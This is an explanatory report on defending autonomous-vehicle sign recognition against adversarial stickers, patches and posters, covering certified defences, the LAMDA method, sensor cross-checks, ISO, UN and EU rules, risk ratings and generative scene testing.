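A certificate removes the dependence on any particular attack. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and outputs the class that the classifier gives most often. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

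$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

in $L_2$ distance can change the output. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose $\sigma=0.25$, and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "stop" and the other 10% "speed limit". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, so $R=0.125\times2.56=0.32$. In practice the program has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so it uses a lower bound for $p_A$. Even if the classifier labeled all 100,000 sampled copies "stop", the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 0.95.

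A certified $L_2$ radius of 0.32 is small. A colour picture 32 pixels on a side contains 3,072 numbers, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}=1.74$. The certificate covers a change to every number only up to about 1.5 grey levels out of 255, or a fifth of a grey level for a picture 224 pixels on a side. AdvGAN's usual perturbations are therefore outside the guarantee, although smoothing may still stop some of them. A sticker of 10 by 10 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 is far outside it, with a length of $0.5\times\sqrt{300}=8.7$.

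Cohen and colleagues certified that their classifier labels 49% of ImageNet photographs correctly under any change with an $L_2$ norm below 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and others raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. The method resembles diffusion purification, but its proof holds however well the attacker knows the model. Proofs for the $L_\infty$ limits used by the RobustBench leaderboard have been harder to get. The leaderboard's entry with a provable figure has a guaranteed accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

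### Guarantees for patches

Patch certificates hold for any change to the pixels inside a patch, as long as the patch is no larger than a set area. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, covers parts of the picture with blank masks. The masks are large enough, and placed close enough together, that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

Suppose there are 36 mask positions. The classifier labels 36 copies of the picture, each masked in a different position. If all the labels agree, the program outputs that label. If the classifier labels 35 copies "speed limit" and one "stop", the program takes the "stop" copy and tries a second mask in each of the 36 positions in turn. If every label is still "stop", the program outputs "stop", because the first mask has probably hidden the patch.

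The proof requires only that the classifier give the correct label under every pair of masks, which a defender can check on clean test images. On ImageNet, 62.1% of images met this condition for a square patch covering 2% of the image, and clean accuracy was 83.9%. The defense requires dozens of classifier passes for each image.

On a 76 cm sign that fills the picture, 2% is a square about 11 cm wide. A PS-GAN patch covers about 1.5% of the picture, so it would fit within that area. The flowers that Doan and colleagues used cover 10% to 20% and would not fit, nor would the ring around the edge of a sign in TSEP-Attack. A guarantee for a single patch also does not cover two separate stickers, as in the RP2 attack. No certificate of this kind applies to a DiffSign poster, because the whole poster is the attack and there is no clean sign underneath.

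### A defence designed for road signs

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained sign classifiers with the help of written descriptions. Their method, LAMDA, uses no adversarial examples in training. A vision-language model describes each type of sign in a sentence, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder converts the descriptions and the class names into vectors, which then stay fixed. Training minimises

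$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{proto}}.$$

The first term of the training loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The second pulls the network's features for a picture towards the description of the correct sign and away from the descriptions of other signs. The third softens the training labels, so that classes with similar names count as partly similar. The best results came with $\lambda=\mu=1$. The car would run only the image classifier, at its usual speed.

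They tested four networks on German and American signs against shadows, patterns of light, and RP2 stickers. The table gives accuracy on German signs for two of the networks, before and after the defence.

| | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 96.0% → 99.99% | 99.0% → 99.99% |
| Light | 75.8% → 79.4% | 71.1% → 75.4% |
| Shadow | 61.4% → 73.9% | 68.1% → 76.3% |
| RP2 stickers | 50.4% → 54.8% | 58.9% → 60.8% |

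LAMDA was the only one of the ten defences compared that improved accuracy under attack for every network on both datasets. JPEG compression, for example, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on RP2 stickers by 8.7 points but lowered it on shadows by 11.8. Randomised smoothing reduced one network's accuracy on clean American signs by 72 points. The comparison left out adversarial training because every method had to train on clean images only.

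The gains are modest, and ResNet-18 still misread 45% of the stickered signs after the defence. The results on clean images also need an independent check, because all four networks reached 99.99% accuracy on German signs with LAMDA, although their accuracy without it ranged from 96.0% to 99.5%.

In the printed test, two paper bars covered about 19% of a real "speed limit 35" sign. The four networks each classified only four photographs of the sign, the farthest taken from 4.6 metres away. They read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases with LAMDA and 6 of 16 without it.

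The digital tests used transfer attacks, computed against two other, fixed classifiers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave tests against attackers with access to the defended network for future work. Defense-GAN and MeanSparse were both less robust against attackers with that access, so LAMDA's figures are best read as measures of resistance to attackers who don't know the car's network.

### Checks across frames and sensors

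A car can also compare the classifier's answer with other evidence. Voting over successive frames removes errors that come and go, but it helps much less against a pattern designed to work from many distances, because most frames then contain the same error. Spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car passes it, makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to add a false one.

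Comparing a sign's apparent size with its measured distance gives a check independent of the classifier. A 60 cm poster 20 metres away appears 30 pixels high to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the software assumes a standard 76 cm stop sign, it will estimate a distance of about 25 metres, while a laser scanner measures 20. The mismatch is a reason for suspicion, though an attacker can avoid it by printing a larger poster. Laser scanners also measure how reflective a surface is. Road signs have a reflective coating that ordinary paper lacks, so a paper poster would be easier to reject than a few stickers on a genuine sign.

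The rule for combining evidence matters as much as the sensors. Suppose an attack on the camera works half the time, whether it tries to hide a stop sign or add one. The car's map omits 10% of real stop signs and wrongly shows one at 1% of other places. Its errors are independent of the camera's.

| Rule | Real stop sign missed | False stop sign accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 5% | 50.5% |
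| Both sources must agree | 55% | 0.5% |

Neither rule protects against both attacks. A designer can use different rules for different signs, for example by accepting a stop sign from either source but requiring both before the car raises its speed. Requiring both would block a false sign with a higher limit, but the car would sometimes drive too slowly.

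## How do engineers and regulators judge the risk to vehicles?

Vehicle engineers sort dangers by cause, then rate how bad the outcome would be and how easily it could happen. An adversarial road sign is hard to classify because it belongs to two categories. The rating for a hidden stop sign can be very low or high, depending mostly on whether the attacker already has a pattern that works on the car.

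### Faults, misjudged scenes and attacks

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error that freezes the software. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that have no fault but still can't cope with a situation, such as a camera that can't detect a sign against a low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks.

Adversarial stickers on a stop sign can make a car misread it even when the camera takes a sharp picture and the network runs exactly as its developers built it. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) would clearly cover this error if mud had caused it, but its scope excludes "cybersecurity threats". A misread sign therefore falls under ISO 21448 if a vandal sprayed it at random, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone computed the pattern to fool the car. The weakness in the network may be the same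 in both cases, and if a company has separate safety and security teams, each could expect the other to deal with it.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose running the two analyses side by side from one shared description of the car's perception system. They also note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The American standard UL 4600 does name adversarial vulnerability as a problem.

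ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of this gap. It covers safety risks from AI components in production road vehicles, including wrong outputs from a model with no fault. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it describes properties that a carmaker can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It also covers training data, testing, and monitoring and retraining after sale. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive of these documents on machine learning, and list redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data among its recommendations. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

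| Document | What it covers | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | 2018 edition in use, third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Misjudgement without a fault | Published 2022, due for revision |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Deliberate attacks | Published 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Published December 2024, due for revision |

Another specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, will cover cybersecurity assurance levels and how hard an attack a component should withstand. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists it as under publication.

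ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) explains that the regulation requires a manufacturer to show it has a system for managing cybersecurity risks during development, during production and after sale. A manufacturer that cannot show this cannot get type approval, the official clearance a vehicle model needs before it goes on sale.

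### Rating a hidden stop sign

Suppose a car brakes for stop signs by itself, and someone alters a sign so that the car does not detect it. Under ISO 26262, engineers score the hazard on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs up to C3, for cases where fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. Together, the scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development process has to be. In the standard's table, scores that add up to 7 give level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

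A car that enters a junction at 30 mph can hit crossing traffic, so severity is S3. Exposure means how often the car approaches a stop sign with traffic crossing, not how often someone tampers with a sign. E3, or 1% to 10% of driving time, is a reasonable guess. At least nine in ten attentive drivers supervising the car would probably see the sign and brake, so controllability is C2. The total is 8, or ASIL B. A driverless car has nobody to step in, so controllability is C3 and the total is 9, or ASIL C. Pavlitska and colleagues also score adversarial inputs as C3 for this reason.

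None of these scores depends on how likely an attack is. The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 addresses that question, and combines an attack's impact with its feasibility. Impact can be severe, major, moderate or negligible, on a scale derived from ISO 26262, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), and a fatal crash counts as severe.

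The standard allows more than one way to rate feasibility. One way is to add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack needs. More points mean a harder attack, so feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24 and very low from 25. The table applies the standard's example points to three ways of hiding the sign. The level chosen for each entry is a judgement, and another assessor might choose differently.

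| | Bag over the sign | Pattern made on a public detector | Pattern made for the car's own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A day at most: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | None: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Access to the sign | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
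| Total | 1 | 8 | 35 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Very low |

The middle column is misleading because the points measure the effort needed to try an attack, not how likely it is to work. Patterns made on public detectors failed in 28 of the 30 combinations that researchers tried on four production cars. An assessor therefore also needs test results for the particular car.

The values in the last column can change over time. The 35 points reflect the effort of finding a pattern that works, which someone has to do only once. If that person posts the file online, the next attacker needs only a printer, a ladder and one evening of work, and the total falls to 1. The rating would then go from very low to high without any change to the car, which is a good reason for Regulation 155 to cover the years after sale.

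Pavlitska and colleagues reach a different rating. They rate an attack that places a crafted object in the scene as medium in feasibility, because it requires physical access, and high in overall risk. Anyone can walk up to a road sign, though, so the harder task there is making a pattern that fools a network the attacker has never seen.

The method also leaves out stealth. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* observes that two attacks with the same impact and feasibility can get the same risk value even if the car's monitoring would detect one far more often than the other. The paper is about the car's internal systems, but the same problem arises at the roadside. For example, a bag and a downloaded pattern both score 1 point, although the next driver will notice the bag and may report it.

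### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A separate paragraph covers unintended errors and faults, and suggests backup systems as one remedy. The Act therefore separates accidents from attacks, much as the vehicle standards do. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares these provisions with machine-learning research and finds shortcomings in them.

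Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. Annex I of the Act, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, lists the EU's vehicle safety regulation among its product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that part of the list, and Article 15 is not one of them. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 restated this rule, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

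The AI Act can still affect vehicles indirectly. Under the amendment on the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those rules could then require carmakers to test against adversarial signs. Implementing Regulation 2026/481 (European Union, 2026) has already updated one such set of rules, for the approval of fully automated vehicles, by adding specifications for automated valet parking. For AI in products that the Act covers more directly, such as toys and machinery, the obligations start on 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

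On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which an official expects to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum attached the same text to two treaties. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one country can sell the car in the others. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such provision.

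Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, record driving data, monitor cars after sale and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that a car has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. An adversarial sign is a hard case for that standard because, by definition, a person still reads it correctly. A driverless car that runs a stop sign because of a few stickers has driven worse than a competent person would, but regulators will see this during approval only if the tests include such a sign.

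The UN rules do not cover assisted driving, which accounts for most of the exposure today. In China, cars with combined driver-assistance functions made up 70% of new passenger car sales in 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role*. China is also drafting mandatory national standards based on the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The Chinese standards will cover Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions but can ask the driver to take over, and Level 4 cars, which do not rely on a driver within their operating area.

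### Why not just knock the sign over?

The best-known objection to this research is that a real attacker would not bother with adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018), co-written by Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the field, uses a stop sign to illustrate this. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any distance or angle. Signs already get knocked over, while a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's network.

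Gilmer and colleagues' second argument has held up better. Signs blow over in storms, some junctions are missing signs, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this, so its designers need controls that stay safe when sign detection fails. With those controls, an adversarial sign causes a kind of failure they have already planned for. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less well would be a poor choice.

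Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised more than fifty papers on defences, rather than research on sign attacks in general. Those papers assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to keep the changes invisible, and found no convincing example. Later research concentrated on visible patches and synthetic signs, which are closer to the realistic attacks they wanted people to study.

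They conceded that a less noticeable attack might give the attacker "better deniability" or last longer before anyone detected it. This is the strongest reason for an attacker to use a pattern instead of covering the sign with a bag. A missing sign is obvious, and a highway department will replace it. Stickers that look like graffiti can stay up for months, and after a crash an investigator might conclude that the car malfunctioned.

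An adversarial pattern can also target particular vehicles. A fallen stop sign endangers every driver at the junction, while an adversarial one leaves human drivers unaffected and may fool only one make of car, which would suit somebody who wanted to damage or blackmail a manufacturer. The attack would also scale better, since one working file could be printed for a thousand junctions. But nobody has published a pattern that works on production cars in general, so these advantages depend on attackers having a better pattern than those published so far.

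The argument that adversarial signs are dangerous because drivers do not notice them is stronger for false signs than for hidden ones. In an assisted car, a driver can still read a stop sign with stickers on it and brake, but a driver who does not know the junction may never learn that a sign has been knocked over. When a person is watching the road, knocking the sign over is therefore more dangerous than putting stickers on it. If an attacker put up a genuine stop sign where none belongs, people would see it, stop, and perhaps report it. Few would report a poster that looks like street art but that the car detects as a stop sign, and the driver might notice nothing wrong until the car brakes suddenly.

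The documented cases of misread adversarial signs come mostly from researchers. A 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists 19 attacks on sign recognition, all of them experiments, and researchers also ran the tests on production cars. As an example of an attack that already happens, Gilmer and colleagues show a photograph of an ordinary stop sign lying on its side. None of this rules out attempts to use adversarial signs maliciously on public roads, because a survey of experiments does not cover police or crash records, and a successful attack could be mistaken for graffiti and a software error.

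Another reply is that a network that misreads a sign because of a few stickers may also fail on harmless patterns, with no attacker involved. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports an example from depth perception. Cars with two cameras estimate distance by matching points between the two pictures, and repeated stripes or checks can make the software match the wrong points. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system judged part of it to be close enough to trigger braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said that "these things can also happen naturally", since fences also have stripes.

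This reply is sound but partly concedes the objection, because Gilmer and colleagues also wanted more work on natural failures. It also applies better to some attacks than to others. An attacker searches for the worst input, and finding one proves that failures exist but not how common they are. Striped fences are common, so the depth error matters even without an attacker. A pattern that took thousands of optimisation steps to find may never occur by chance.

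### Generated scenes as tests

To find out how common failures are, engineers need many realistic scenes, including ones too rare or dangerous to film. Generators can help produce these scenes. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a GAN to make sunny driving footage look snowy or rainy. They trained it on frames from a public driving dataset and on 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of each kind of weather, after removing frames that showed windscreen wipers.

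No pairs of pictures showing the same road in sun and snow were available, so the snowy pictures were made with UNIT, a method that does not need such pairs. One network compresses a sunny picture into a latent code that both kinds of weather share, and a generator for snow draws a new picture from that code. A discriminator trains the generator to make pictures that look like real snowy ones. Another loss penalizes differences between the original picture and the result of turning it snowy and then sunny again, which keeps the road in place.

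The test itself needs no correct answers. Changing the weather should barely change the direction of the road, so a steering network should give nearly the same angle for both versions. With $f$ as the steering network, $\tau$ as the weather change and $b$ as the allowed difference in degrees, the number of failures is

$$\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\,|f(x_i)-f(\tau(x_i))|>b\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Zhang and colleagues ran it on three steering networks from the Udacity contest.

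| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

The two driving episodes contain 20,826 frames. If each test used all of them, Autumn failed on 56% of snowy frames at the 10-degree limit, and Rwightman failed on 1.6%. Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the contest, so the test exposed a weakness that the ranking did not show.

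Autumn's results in rain look odd, though. Every frame that changed its steering angle by more than 10 degrees also changed it by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suggested that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is flicker in the generated rain. Autumn steers by optical flow, the movement of points from one frame to the next, but the GAN converts each frame separately. If the rain's texture flickers between frames, the flow would be meaningless, and the test would have measured a flaw in the footage. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) recounts that Zhang and colleagues had criticised earlier tools because unrealistic pictures made it hard to tell whether the driving system or the test was at fault, a problem that a GAN reduces but does not remove.

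Newer generators, such as Wayve's GAIA models and Nvidia's Cosmos, can produce video of whole drives from a description or a planned movement, so engineers can test how a system's decisions change what it sees next. The same question of realism applies, and the UN rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A network that steers wrongly by the same amount in sun and snow passes DeepRoad's test. A network that steers correctly but would drive too fast for an icy road also passes, because the test measures only steering.

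If a system handles 10,000 independent generated scenes without a failure, its failure rate on scenes from that generator is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies to real roads only as far as the generator reproduces them, and it is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker. If the system fails on one scene in a million, a random test of 10,000 scenes would miss the problem 99% of the time, but an attacker who can follow the network's gradient can search for such scenes directly.

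Instead of drawing random scenes, developers can search in the same way, adjusting a generator's latent code until their own system fails, as Song and colleagues did with digits. They can then check whether the scene is realistic and the failure is real. A search that finds no failures is better evidence of safety than a random test that finds none, but only against attackers who search no harder than the developers did.
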